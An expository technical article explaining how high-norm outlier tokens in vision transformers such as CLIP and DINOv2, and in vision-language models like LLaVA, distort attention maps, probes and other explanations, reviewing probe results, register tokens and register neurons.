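# How high-norm tokens mislead explanations of vision-language models

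## How a vision-language model represents an image, and what explanations assume

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and produces text, such as a caption for a photograph or an answer to a question about it. When the answer matters, a user or an auditor may want to know which part of the image it depended on. Researchers have several tools that try to show this by highlighting or labeling regions. Nearly all of these tools rely on how the model stores an image, as a grid of vectors with one for each small square. In many models, a handful of these vectors become far longer than the rest and carry little information about their own squares. An explanation that treats them like any other vector can point to the wrong part of the image.

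### From 576 patches to an answer

LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant) is a convenient example because its design is about as simple as such models get. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023, *Visual Instruction Tuning*) built it by connecting two existing networks, CLIP's image encoder and the language model Vicuna, through a small new network called the projector.

A few months later, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced an improved version, LLaVA-1.5, which works on images of 336 by 336 pixels. Its encoder cuts each image into 576 patches, in 24 rows of 24, and each patch is 14 by 14 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, a patch is a list of 588 numbers.

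The encoder is a vision transformer, a design that *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) adapted from language processing with as few changes as possible. It multiplies each patch's pixel values by a learned matrix to get a vector of 1,024 entries, which is the patch's token. A token is the vector that a transformer keeps for one patch or one piece of text and updates layer by layer. The encoder adds a learned position embedding to each token, since otherwise identical patches of sky in the corner and the middle of the image would have identical tokens. It also adds a [CLS] token at the front of the sequence, whose final state serves as a summary of the whole image. So 577 tokens enter the first of 24 layers.

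A layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, a small network that works on each token alone. Neither overwrites the token. Each adds its result to what is already there, so that the token at position *i* after layer *l* is

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

in the notation of Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, where *a* is the output of the attention part and *f* that of the feed-forward part. This running sum is the residual stream.

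A token's norm is the length of its vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Before either part of an encoder layer processes a token, layer normalisation shifts and rescales the token's entries to a standard mean and spread, which removes most of the difference in norm between tokens. The norm still matters in the residual stream, where nothing rescales the running sum, so a layer's update of ordinary size barely changes the direction of a very long vector.

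Attention works with three vectors per token. The layer multiplies each normalised token by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update token *i*, it compares the query of *i* with the key of every token *j*, turns the comparisons into attention weights, and uses these to average the values:

$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

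Here *d* is the number of entries in a query, and α<sub>ij</sub> is the attention weight that token *i* gives to token *j*. In an encoder of this size, each layer runs 16 of these computations in parallel and then combines their outputs. Each computation is called a head and has *d* = 64.

An attention head's weights are positive and sum to one, so a head with no useful information to retrieve must still put its weight somewhere. Language models often put it on a fixed, nearly meaningless token, called an attention sink. How much a token contributes depends on its value vector as well as its weight, so a token can receive half of all the weight and add almost nothing if its value vector is close to zero.

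The encoder passes its output to the projector, which is a single matrix in the first LLaVA and a two-layer network in LLaVA-1.5. The projector converts each patch's token separately into a vector of the same length as the language model's word embeddings, so 576 tokens go in and 576 come out, in the same order. The language model receives these image tokens along with the tokens of the question. The image tokens do not resemble words at this point, and Neo and colleagues note that decoding them through the vocabulary yields nothing meaningful.

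The language model is also a transformer and by far the largest component, with more than 95% of the parameters in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. Unlike the encoder, it uses a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. When the image comes before the question, the image tokens therefore cannot receive information from the question, so the model computes them identically whatever the user asks. Only the later text tokens can select image information based on the question. To generate text, the model converts the final vector at the last position into a score for every entry in its vocabulary, picks the next token, appends it and repeats.

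Liu and colleagues trained the first LLaVA in two stages. They trained only the projector on 595,000 image-caption pairs, then the projector and the language model together on 158,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning exercises. The encoder's weights stayed frozen throughout, so any oddity that CLIP's training had left in the tokens passed to the projector, and only the projector and language model could adapt to it.

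Later models differ more in their token counts than in their design. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, treats LLaVA as the minimal template for systems built around a language model, and *Script* (2025), a paper on discarding unneeded image tokens, lists several successors with the same three parts. One of them, LLaVA-Video, encodes each video frame into 729 tokens but passes on only 169 per frame, or 10,816 for 64 frames. Such a model no longer has one token for each patch, even nominally.

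### Matching images with text, and writing about them

CLIP, which supplied LLaVA's encoder, is itself a vision-language model, but it is contrastive and cannot generate text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. One encoder turns the image into a single vector, and another turns the text into one. For a batch of *N* pairs, training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between the two vectors) of the *N* true pairs and lowers that of the *N*² − *N* false ones. Their batch size of 32,768 gives about a billion false pairs. The team first tried training the network to predict the captions, but switched to matching because it was much more efficient.

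A generative model such as LLaVA produces its answer piece by piece, so an explanation of it must account for the probability of a word, whereas an explanation of CLIP must account for a similarity score. The two models also use different outputs of nearly the same encoder. CLIP's score depends on the image-level summary, and its training sets no target for any single patch token. LLaVA passes those patch tokens to its language model.

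### What the explanations read

An attention map colours each patch by the attention weight its token receives from a chosen token. In an encoder, the chosen token is usually [CLS], with the weights averaged over the heads of the last layer. In a language model, it is a word in the question or answer. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that people usually read such a map as showing where the model "sees" while it processes that word.

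Gradient attributions measure how much the output would change if one part of the input changed slightly. Integrated gradients, a common variant, adds up these sensitivities in small steps along a path from a neutral input to the real one. Neo and colleagues used it with 50 steps to rank LLaVA's image tokens by their contribution to the answer "Yes".

Researchers usually decode single tokens with the logit lens, which applies the language model's output layer to a token at an intermediate layer and reads off the most likely word. In a photograph of a patterned sweater, Neo and colleagues found tokens on the sweater that decoded to "diam", presumably the start of "diamond".

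Learned features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a token *x* as a sum of a few components. Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, use the standard form:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec} f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Training brings the reconstruction close to *x* and penalises the sum of the activations in *f*, which makes most of them zero. To find out what a feature represents, Varma and colleagues retrieved the nine patches whose tokens activated it most and had another vision-language model caption them.

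### The shared assumption

In each case, the last step is to assume that a token represents the image patch at its position. Gradients traced back to the pixels avoid this assumption in principle, because they pass through the encoder's mixing of information across patches, but gradients that stop at the image tokens still depend on it.

Researchers made this assumption about text before they applied it to images. In text, it means treating a token deep inside the network as if it still stood for the word it started from. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) found that people relied on it without justification when they read attention between tokens as attention between words, added up the attention a position receives across layers, or trained classifiers on tokens without checking how much information about the word remained.

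Nothing in the architecture forces the token at position *i* to represent the patch at *i*. The attention output for that position is a weighted average over the whole image, and the patch at *i* can have any weight in it. Every layer adds another such average. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads attend to most of the image even in the lowest layers. The residual connection favours the original patch, since a token keeps its starting vector until the layers' additions outweigh it, but training can override this tendency.

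Brunner and colleagues measured how much tokens mix information from different words in BERT, a text transformer, by computing how sensitive each token is to each input word. A token's own word accounted for a median of 30.6% of this sensitivity after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, the largest contributor was a different word for 30% of tokens. Yet a learned linear map could still recover the right word for 93% of tokens in the last layer. A token can evidently draw mostly on other words and still be identifiable, which may be why the assumption has worked so well in practice.

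The best evidence that image tokens still represent their own patches comes from Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*. They compared tokens in the final block of a vision transformer with all the input patches, and found that tokens from the interior of the image resembled their own patch most. They credit the residual connections, because a token's dependence on its own patch was much weaker in the attention output alone, before the residual addition. Much of the localisation disappeared when they trained the network to classify from the average of all tokens instead of from [CLS].

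*What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) also finds that tokens retain positional information through most of the network, but not in the last layer, which mixes them so thoroughly that a single patch token was enough to classify 75.75% of the test images on average. If that holds for CLIP, it matters whether a system like LLaVA takes its tokens from before or after the last layer. Liu and colleagues tried both.

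These findings describe typical tokens. Raghu and colleagues computed each similarity score over thousands of images, so a few atypical tokens that appear in different places in different images would barely affect it.

Another weakness of attention maps is that part of what they display may have no bearing on the result. Brunner and colleagues proved that when a sequence has at least two more tokens than a head's value vectors have entries, infinitely many sets of attention weights generally give the same output. LLaVA's encoder has 577 tokens and 64 entries per value vector, so by their formula the weights can vary in at least 512 independent directions without changing the head's output.

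### High-norm tokens

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found tokens that violate the assumption. Their main case is DINOv2-g, the largest of a family of encoders that learn from images without labels or captions. Most of its patch tokens leave the network with a norm between 0 and 100, but 2.37% have a norm above 150, a cutoff the researchers chose by hand because the two groups are clearly separated. These high-norm tokens, or outliers, have roughly ten times the usual norm. They sit mostly on plain background, on patches that closely resemble their neighbours, and probing suggests that they hold information about the whole image and little about their own patch. They appear even though, as Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, DINOv2's training includes a task that rewards tokens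 for keeping local information. Neo and colleagues found about three outliers per image in LLaVA-1.5, counting every image token whose norm was more than two standard deviations above the mean.

Which tokens count as outliers depends on the cutoff. Baxevanakis and colleagues take the top 2% of each model's tokens, even if none of them stand apart from the rest. Varma and colleagues took the top 2.37% in DINOv2-small and concluded that the outliers carry texture and background, which does not fit the view that they carry information about the whole image. But Darcet and colleagues saw outliers only in the three largest DINOv2 sizes, so the tokens from the small model may be of a different kind. Varma and colleagues also relied on captions of the patches under the tokens, and it is in doubt whether a patch shows what its token carries, though a cross-check with CLIP gave similar results.

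An artifact is a bright spot, in an attention map or a map of token norms, that does not correspond to relevant image content. Not every such spot is a high-norm outlier. In DINOv2-g the two maps look nearly identical. In DINOv2-L, the next smaller model that Baxevanakis and colleagues show, a dominant spot in the attention map has no counterpart in the norm map, and they call it a high-attention token instead.

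Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model that classifies photographs of skin lesions uses the lesion or the ruler next to it. The attention map is brightest on a patch of bare skin in the corner. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that high-norm tokens attract strong attention from [CLS], so one would expect this map whether the model relied on the lesion or the ruler. The auditor might report a dependence on background that does not exist, or miss a real dependence on the ruler because the bright spot makes the rest of the map look dark. Asking about a different object may not help, because Kang and colleagues found that in LLaVA-1.5 the same irrelevant patches received high attention for both "knife" and "cup".

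## What linear probes find in high-norm tokens

A linear probe is a linear model trained to predict some property of an image or patch from a single token, while the network that produced the token stays frozen. If the probe predicts the property correctly on new images, the token contains that information in a form that a weighted sum of its entries can recover. Much of what researchers believe about the content of high-norm tokens comes from three probes that Darcet and colleagues ran on DINOv2-g in 2023.

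The researchers were investigating a failure of LOST, a method for finding objects in images without labels. LOST works well with DINO, but with its successor, DINOv2, it did no better than with encoders trained on labelled images. Yet DINOv2 was strong on other tasks that depend on local detail, such as estimating depth. DINO's attention maps outlined objects, while DINOv2's had stray bright spots in the background, and the tokens at these spots had extreme norms.

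### Where and when the tokens appear

Darcet and colleagues chose a cutoff of 150 for DINOv2-g, which falls between two separate peaks in the histogram of token norms. Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2024) measured average norms on 500 images in *SINDER* and found 434.0 for the outliers and 57.6 for the other tokens, so a somewhat different cutoff would probably change little in this model.

The network learns to produce these tokens only after a third of training, and they separate from the others around layer 15 of 40. *DINOv3* (2025) also reports them in a newer 7-billion-parameter encoder, which produced high-norm patches in the sky and other empty areas when trained without a countermeasure.

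The evidence that outliers fall on redundant patches comes from comparing each patch with its four neighbours right after the embedding step, before attention had mixed any tokens. Outliers were also more common near the border of the image, perhaps because people tend to centre the subject of a photograph. In the released DINOv2, the outliers also fell in vertical stripes, which the team traced to how the training code resized position embeddings.

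It is less clear why only some models have outliers. Darcet and colleagues found no artifacts in a masked autoencoder, which learns only by reconstructing hidden patches, and they suspect that outliers arise only with a training objective that involves the whole image. But DINO also has such an objective and shows no outliers, and they say they could not determine which aspects of training are responsible.

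### The three probes

One probe predicted where in the image a token came from. The encoder adds this information to every token before the first layer, so the probe's accuracy shows how much of it remains at the output. The probe found the exact position for 41.7% of ordinary tokens and 22.8% of outliers. The average distance between the predicted and true positions was 0.79 for ordinary tokens and 5.09 for outliers. With hundreds of possible positions, 22.8% is far above chance, so the outliers had lost much of this information but not all of it.

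Another probe reconstructed the pixels of each token's own patch, with an error of 18.38 for ordinary tokens and 25.23 for outliers. Outliers tend to sit on plain patches, which should if anything be easier to reconstruct, so the gap may understate how much pixel information the outliers have lost.

Darcet and colleagues describe training one probe per task, and ordinary tokens outnumber outliers by about 40 to 1, so ordinary tokens presumably dominated the fit for both results. The probes could therefore have missed position information that outliers encode differently, which a probe fitted to outliers alone might find.

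The remaining probe tested for information about the whole image. For each image in a labelled dataset, the team picked one token at random, either an ordinary one or an outlier, and trained a classifier to predict the image's class from that token alone. They ran this test on 14 datasets, and did the same with [CLS]. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly on eight of the datasets.

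| Dataset | Ordinary token | High-norm token | [CLS] |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1,000 everyday classes) | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
| Aircraft | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Cars | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |
| CUB (birds) | 18.6 | 84.9 | 91.3 |
| Flowers | 59.5 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| Pets | 47.8 | 94.1 | 96.9 |
| Caltech-101 | 73.2 | 97.6 | 96.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (ten broad classes) | 97.1 | 99.3 | 99.4 |

A linear probe on a single high-norm token identifies the type of an aircraft four times out of five, even though the token's position is a patch of background that should contain almost no information about the type. The random choice of token does not explain this, since repeating it moved the Aircraft scores by only about half a point. The accuracy gap between high-norm and ordinary tokens is largest where the classes differ in fine details. It is small on CIFAR-10, where probes on ordinary tokens already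 classify nearly every image correctly.

The gap on ImageNet is unusually small, at 3.2 points, but later measurements found a larger one. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) probed DINOv2-L and got 84.5% from an outlier, 85.6% from [CLS] and 73.3% from the token at the centre of the image. The central token is a demanding comparison because its patch often lies on the object.

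How well a probe does on an ordinary token also depends on how the model was trained. Raghu and colleagues found that probes on single patch tokens did very poorly in a vision transformer trained to classify from [CLS]. When the model was trained to classify from the average of all tokens instead, the tokens were largely interchangeable in the later layers. A wide gap in probe performance between outliers and ordinary tokens can therefore mean that the outliers hold a lot of information about the image, or that the ordinary tokens hold very little.

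Darcet and colleagues concluded that large, sufficiently trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and use their tokens to store, process and retrieve information about the whole image. The probes provide evidence about storage. To test the rest of the hypothesis, the team trained models with extra register tokens, and the outliers disappeared from the image patches.

### Are the outliers the same in every image?

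Wang and colleagues studied the same model and inferred nearly the opposite, that the outliers contain essentially no information about the input, local or global. Within an image, the outliers in DINOv2-g point in almost the same direction. The average angle between them was 3.1 degrees, compared with 72.8 degrees between patch tokens in general. When the researchers averaged each image's outliers and compared these averages across images, the angle was only 5.5 degrees. They could also predict the direction from the network's weights alone.

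If that were strictly true, no probe could use an outlier to tell aircraft apart. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, offer an explanation based on the registers of a DINOv2-g trained with them, which have the same extreme norms. The register with the highest norm had an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images. A few enormous entries, nearly the same in every image, account for nearly all of the vector's length and so for nearly all of the similarity. The other entries can still vary with the image. Layer normalisation shrinks the enormous entries before attention uses the token, and the matrices that compute keys and values can give them zero weight, as can a linear probe.

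The measurements from Wang and colleagues are compatible with this. Two vectors of length 434 that lie 5.5 degrees apart differ by a vector of length 42, which is nearly three quarters of the norm of an ordinary token and large enough to encode a description of the image. The angles show that the outliers share a large constant part, and the classification probes show that they also contain information that varies with the image.

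### What held up in other models

Darcet and colleagues ran these probes on one model. In 2026, Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the work and extended it to other vision transformers: DINO, smaller versions of DINOv2, DeiT3 (which learns from labelled images), OpenCLIP (an open counterpart of CLIP), and two hierarchical designs, Swin and PVT. They probed six models and treated the 2% of tokens with the highest norms in each as outliers. In the table, the first number in each cell is for ordinary tokens and the second is for outliers.

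| Model | Position, % correct | Pixel error | ImageNet class, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-g | 45.5 / 7.6 | 337 / 926 | 50.0 / 68.3 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8 / 8.2 | 573 / 984 | 59.2 / 69.5 |
| DeiT3-M | 7.5 / 7.1 | 801 / 1,506 | 69.2 / 79.0 |
| DINOv2-small | 28.1 / 19.2 | 383 / 522 | 55.6 / 57.0 |
| Swin-S | 19.4 / 13.4 | 3,945 / 3,687 | 74.1 / 76.2 |
| PVT-b2 | 37.8 / 100.0 | 3,826 / 5,132 | 69.3 / 63.5 |

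The original findings replicated in full on DINOv2-g, and the gaps between outlier and ordinary patches in predicting position and ImageNet class were wider than in the original. Outlier patches were about 2.5 times as likely as ordinary ones to lie in areas with little information. In OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M, linear probes on outlier tokens also predicted the image's class about ten points more accurately than probes on ordinary tokens, and reconstructed the patch's own pixels much less accurately. The OpenCLIP-B result matters most here because that model is the closest of the six to the encoder in LLaVA.

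The position results are mixed. In DeiT3-M, the probe was nearly as accurate on one kind of token as on the other, and its guesses were closer on average for outliers. In OpenCLIP-B, it was right slightly more often on outliers but further off when wrong, with an average distance of 6.38 against 3.87 for ordinary tokens. Always guessing the centre of the image would have given 5.35. Baxevanakis and colleagues count OpenCLIP-B as support for the original claim, but they also say that accuracy is the better measure, and the accuracy result goes against the claim. Accuracy is below 8% even for ordinary tokens in these two models, so the outliers had little positional information to lose. DINOv2 keeps more positional information, which the researchers attribute to the part of its training that rewards local information.

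High-norm tokens depend less on model size than the DINOv2 family suggests. Baxevanakis and colleagues found outliers in DeiT3-S and OpenCLIP-B, both under 300 million parameters, and OpenCLIP-B had at least as many as the much larger OpenCLIP-H. *Registers in Small Vision Transformers* (Bach et al., 2025) also reports high-norm tokens in small models. Darcet and colleagues had already noted outliers in the base sizes of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III in their 2023 paper, so these findings correct a common reading of that paper more than the paper itself.

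The hierarchical models, Swin and PVT, do not follow this pattern. Swin limits attention to small windows of the image, and PVT merges patches in stages into a coarse grid. In Swin-S, probes reconstructed pixels better from outliers than from ordinary tokens, but predicted position less well. In PVT-b2, they predicted position perfectly from outliers but did worse than with ordinary tokens on the other two tasks. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute PVT's position result to its convolutions, which keep neighbouring patches together in every block, and they found that accuracy rose steadily with the norm. The score could also be perfect if the high-norm tokens always occupied the same few cells of the grid, and it would then tell us little about what they store.

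Results from outside the transformer family support the same conclusion. *Norm or Direction?* (2026) tested two image models related to Mamba, an architecture without attention. In MambaOut, a classifier did best when it used only the tokens with the highest norms, but in VMamba it improved as lower-norm tokens were added. A high norm is therefore evidence of global information in plain vision transformers such as DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, and an auditor with a different kind of encoder would need to rerun the probes.

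### High norm, high attention and artifacts

Darcet and colleagues used "artifact", "outlier" and "high-norm token" interchangeably, which caused no problems in DINOv2-g. The terms are not interchangeable in DINOv2-L, where Baxevanakis and colleagues found high-attention tokens, which receive a disproportionate share of attention from [CLS] without having a high norm.

In that model's last layer, the team found tokens with unusually long keys but unusually short queries and values. Only a few of these tokens also had high norms at the output. Because its value is so short, such a token can look bright in the attention map but contribute less than its brightness suggests.

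Other high-attention tokens do contribute. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports both cases in DINOv2-g. In early and middle layers, many heads put their attention on tokens whose value vectors were less than a fifth of the usual length, so the heads did almost nothing. In deeper layers, the tokens that received the most attention had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector to every other token. The attention maps look alike in both cases.

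An encoder can also hold information about the whole image in background tokens without giving them high norms. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, found the patch token most similar to [CLS] in each image and checked whether it lay inside the human-drawn box around the object. It did for 42.7% of images in an ordinary vision transformer, compared with 68.4% in a ResNet, an older convolutional design. Adding registers removed the high norms but left the score at 41.5%. DINO has no high-norm tokens and still scored only 45.3%. Shi and colleagues conclude that high norms are a late symptom of the encoder spreading information about the object into the background from the start of training. Similarity to [CLS] is a looser measure than a probe, but the result means that tokens may not describe their own patches even when none of them has a high norm.

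The terminology remains unsettled. In *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025) reserve "artifact token" for tokens that look normal until someone masks the existing outliers, then develop high norms and attract attention in their place. Claims about artifacts in different papers may therefore concern different tokens.

### Why a top-2% cutoff always finds outliers

Darcet and colleagues got the 2.37% figure for DINOv2-g by observing two groups of tokens and counting the smaller one. A fixed rule that labels the top 2% of tokens by norm as outliers made it possible to treat all six models alike. But in an encoder with 576 patches per image, this rule labels an average of 11 or 12 tokens per image as outliers even if every token has almost the same norm.

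The distribution of token norms differs between models. Baxevanakis and colleagues found two clear peaks in OpenCLIP-B. DeiT3-S has a single broad peak with a long tail, from about 900 to 1,400, and its norm maps look noisy without having distinct spots. The norms in DINOv2-B form one narrow, symmetrical peak, and nothing in its maps stands out. The 2% rule can also mislabel tokens where outliers do exist. It counts some ordinary tokens as outliers if outliers make up less than 2% of tokens, and some outliers as ordinary if they make up more.

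Baxevanakis and colleagues included DINOv2-small as a contrast because its norm maps show no artifacts. Its supposed outliers resemble their neighbours less than ordinary patches do, so they do not sit on redundant patches. They still did nine points worse on position and had a 36% higher pixel error. Differences of that size can evidently appear without any separate group of tokens. The gap on image class was only 1.4 points. The ten-point class gaps in OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M are therefore hard to attribute to the cutoff, as are their pixel errors, which were 72% and 88% higher for outliers. The small differences in position are much weaker evidence.

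*Randomized-MLP Regularization Improves Domain Adaptation and Interpretability in DINOv2* (2025) reports that DINOv2-small also repurposes patches, contrary to the view that it lacks high-norm tokens. Varma and colleagues applied the 2.37% rule to layer 8 of this model. Removing the five strongest learned features from the selected tokens changed the model's representation by 0.31%, compared with 0.65% for a sample of all tokens. This would be expected if most of the selected tokens were ordinary, but it does not prove that they were. Plotting the norms before choosing a cutoff takes little effort and would settle many such questions.

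### Readable information and used information

A probe's failure is weaker evidence than its success. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a linear probe tests only whether information is linearly decodable, and cites cases in which a nonlinear probe recovered structure that linear ones had missed. When linear probes recover position and pixels poorly from outlier tokens, we can safely conclude only that this information is harder to read from them. It may be gone, or present in a form that a linear probe cannot extract.

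When a probe succeeds, it shows that the information is in the token, but the model may never use it. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, a representation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. One way to test whether the model uses the information is to remove what the probe relies on and see whether the model performs worse. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes an early experiment of this kind on language models, in which a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the information mattered for the task.

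Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, show how much a token's decodability and its causal effect can differ in a vision transformer. They trained a 12-layer model to count black squares and rectangles on a grid, which it did without error. Then they copied single tokens from the model's run on one image into its run on another, for instance from an image with two objects into an image with one, and checked whether the answer changed. They also trained probes to read the count from the same tokens.

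In the middle layers, the probes recovered little about the count from the tokens on the objects. Yet copying one of these tokens from the two-object image changed the model's answer from one to two, even when it was copied onto a patch that already had an object. In the final layers, the probes read the count from object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but copying those tokens no longer had any effect. The probes could read the count from the [CLS] token by the middle layers, but copying it changed the answer only near the end. Anyone relying on the probes alone would have misidentified which tokens affected the answer at nearly every depth. The model was small and the task artificial, so the exact layers may differ in DINOv2 or CLIP.

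The final-layer result applies directly to high-norm tokens, because Darcet and colleagues probed tokens at the encoder's output. No attention layer follows, so [CLS] can no longer take information from these tokens, and a high probe score there cannot show that [CLS] relied on them earlier. In a system like LLaVA, the patch tokens go on to a language model, which could use the information the probes find, but results on registers are a reason not to assume that it does. Jiang and colleagues read the ImageNet class from a trained register with 83.1% accuracy, but *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, 2026) reports that replacing the registers' content with content from another image barely affects performance.

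## Experiments that move or absorb the outliers in the vision encoder

Researchers have studied what an encoder uses its outliers for by training encoders with extra tokens, moving outliers between patches in trained encoders, and removing outliers.

### Training with register tokens

A register token is a learned vector that Darcet and colleagues add to the sequence after the encoder has turned the patches into tokens. Like [CLS], it doesn't correspond to any patch and starts with the same value for every image. It takes part in attention in every layer, so it can collect information from other tokens and pass it on. The team discards the registers at the output and keeps only [CLS] and the patch tokens. The idea comes from the Memory Transformer, a translation model from 2020.

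The team trained DINOv2 (large), OpenCLIP (base) and DeiT-III (base) with and without registers. Adding registers removed the outliers from the patch tokens of all three encoders. For DINOv2, the team also plotted the registers' norms and found that the high norms were now all in the registers. One register was enough to clear the visible artifacts from the attention maps, but the team used four, which add less than 2% to the computation.

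Accuracy was about the same with registers as without them. A linear classifier on DINOv2's output rose from 84.3% to 84.8% on ImageNet, DeiT-III stayed at 84.7%, and OpenCLIP fell from 78.2% to 78.1%. Baxevanakis and colleagues found gains of 0.4 to 0.7 points in all four released sizes of DINOv2. Jiang and colleagues point out that the versions with and without registers were trained separately, so differences this small could be due to chance.

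The register seems to take over the outliers' role. On the Aircraft dataset, a probe classified 73.3% of images correctly from an outlier in a model without registers, and 71.1% from the register in a model with one. The other patch tokens hardly changed, as probes found the exact position of 66.3% of ordinary tokens without registers and 65.8% of all patch tokens with them. Registers therefore repair the few patches that would have become outliers, but do not make the rest more local.

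### Finding objects without labels

The largest measured benefit is in object discovery with LOST, the method whose failure on DINOv2 prompted the investigation. LOST compares the features of every pair of patches and connects the pairs whose similarity is positive. The patch with the fewest connections becomes the seed, since an object usually covers less of the image than the background. LOST then adds patches that resemble the seed and draws a box around the region. An outlier in the background can resemble very few other patches, so LOST could easily choose it as the seed and draw the box in the wrong place.

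Darcet and colleagues measured the percentage of images in which the box correctly located an object. In each cell, the first number is without registers and the second is with them.

| Encoder | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-L | 35.3 / 55.4 | 40.2 / 60.0 | 26.9 / 42.0 |
| DeiT-III-B | 11.7 / 27.1 | 13.1 / 32.7 | 10.7 / 25.1 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 38.8 / 37.1 | 44.3 / 42.0 | 31.0 / 27.9 |

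On VOC 2007, registers closed about three quarters of the gap between DINOv2 and the original DINO, which scores 61.9. OpenCLIP got slightly worse with registers on all three datasets, even though its outliers had disappeared too.

The likely reason is the choice of features. LOST can compare patches by their keys, queries or values, and the team used keys for DINOv2 but values for the other two encoders. When they plotted all three for OpenCLIP without registers, the background spots were obvious in the keys and queries but absent from the values. The matrix that computes the values apparently filters out the outliers, so the features LOST used had no artifacts to remove. This makes OpenCLIP's attention maps harder to interpret, because they are computed from the keys and queries and leave out the values, which determine what each patch contributes.

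### Clean attention maps in large models

Registers make an attention map look better, but the map may still not show what the [CLS] summary is based on. Lappe and Giese added up the last-layer attention from [CLS] to patches and to registers in the four released sizes of DINOv2 with registers (21 million to 1.1 billion parameters). Most of it went to patches in the small and base models, but more went to registers in the large and giant models. For some images, almost none of the giant model's attention went to patches.

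A token with a high attention weight can still contribute little to the output, so Lappe and Giese also blocked the attention to one kind of token at a time and recomputed the [CLS] output. They checked whether the restricted output placed the same images close together as the full output did. With patches alone, the match was nearly perfect in the two smaller models and poor in the giant one, where the registers alone gave a better match. A classifier trained on the full output did badly in the two larger models when it received only the part that came from patches.

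For one image, the part of the giant model's attention output that came from patch tokens had a cosine similarity of −0.0092 with the full output, so the two were nearly orthogonal. The attention map for that image was clean, but it showed the source of a component that was almost irrelevant to the full output. Lappe and Giese note that the mismatch is not this severe for every image.

The giant model has a similar problem even without registers. Its [CLS] token has nearly reached its final value before the last layer, and the residual connection carries it forward, so that layer's attention to patches changes it only slightly. Lappe and Giese recommend that future encoders have no registers, and no [CLS] token in the hidden layers, if people will interpret their attention maps.

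The probes of Darcet and colleagues found that the patch tokens keep their local content. Lappe and Giese's finding doesn't contradict this, because they studied only what [CLS] takes from those tokens in the last layer. The registers got their information about the image from the patches in earlier layers, and a last-layer map doesn't show that transfer. The finding therefore matters most for explanations of the [CLS] summary, and less for a system like LLaVA, which passes the patch tokens to its language model.

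### The neurons that create outliers

Retraining a large encoder takes a lot of compute, and most released encoders have no registers. Jiang and colleagues looked for the part of a trained network that produces the outliers, mainly in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, a base-size encoder with patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

The researchers ran 1,000 ImageNet images through the vision encoder and recorded the largest patch norm after each attention part and each feed-forward part. This norm jumped after the feed-forward part of layer 6. The strongest attention from [CLS] to any single patch rose right afterwards, which suggests that the high norm comes first and attracts the attention.

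A neuron, in this context, is one hidden unit of a feed-forward part. It computes a single number for each token, its activation. Leaving out a constant, the feed-forward part's output for token *i* is

$$f_i = \sum_n a_n(i)\, w_n$$

where *a<sub>n</sub>(i)* is the activation of neuron *n* and *w<sub>n</sub>* is a vector that stays the same for every token and every image. A few very large activations are enough to give a token an extreme norm.

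In layer 6, the team averaged each neuron's activation at the strongest outlier and at a randomly chosen ordinary patch. Fewer than ten neurons had consistently high activations at the outlier. These neurons were active at all the outlier positions in an image and almost nowhere else.

To find such neurons automatically, the team wrote a short algorithm. It takes a set of *M* images and marks as outliers, in each image *I<sub>m</sub>*, the set *O<sub>m</sub>* of positions whose norm exceeds a threshold. It then gives every neuron a score, which is its average activation at those positions:

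$$s_n = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{1}{|O_m|}\sum_{p \in O_m} a_n(I_m, p)$$

The neurons with the highest scores are the register neurons. For OpenCLIP, the team set the norm threshold at 75, searched up to layer 5, before the outliers appear, and kept the top ten neurons. For DINOv2-L, they set the threshold at 150, searched up to layer 17 and kept the top 45. The person running the algorithm has to choose all three settings, so they still need to inspect the norms first.

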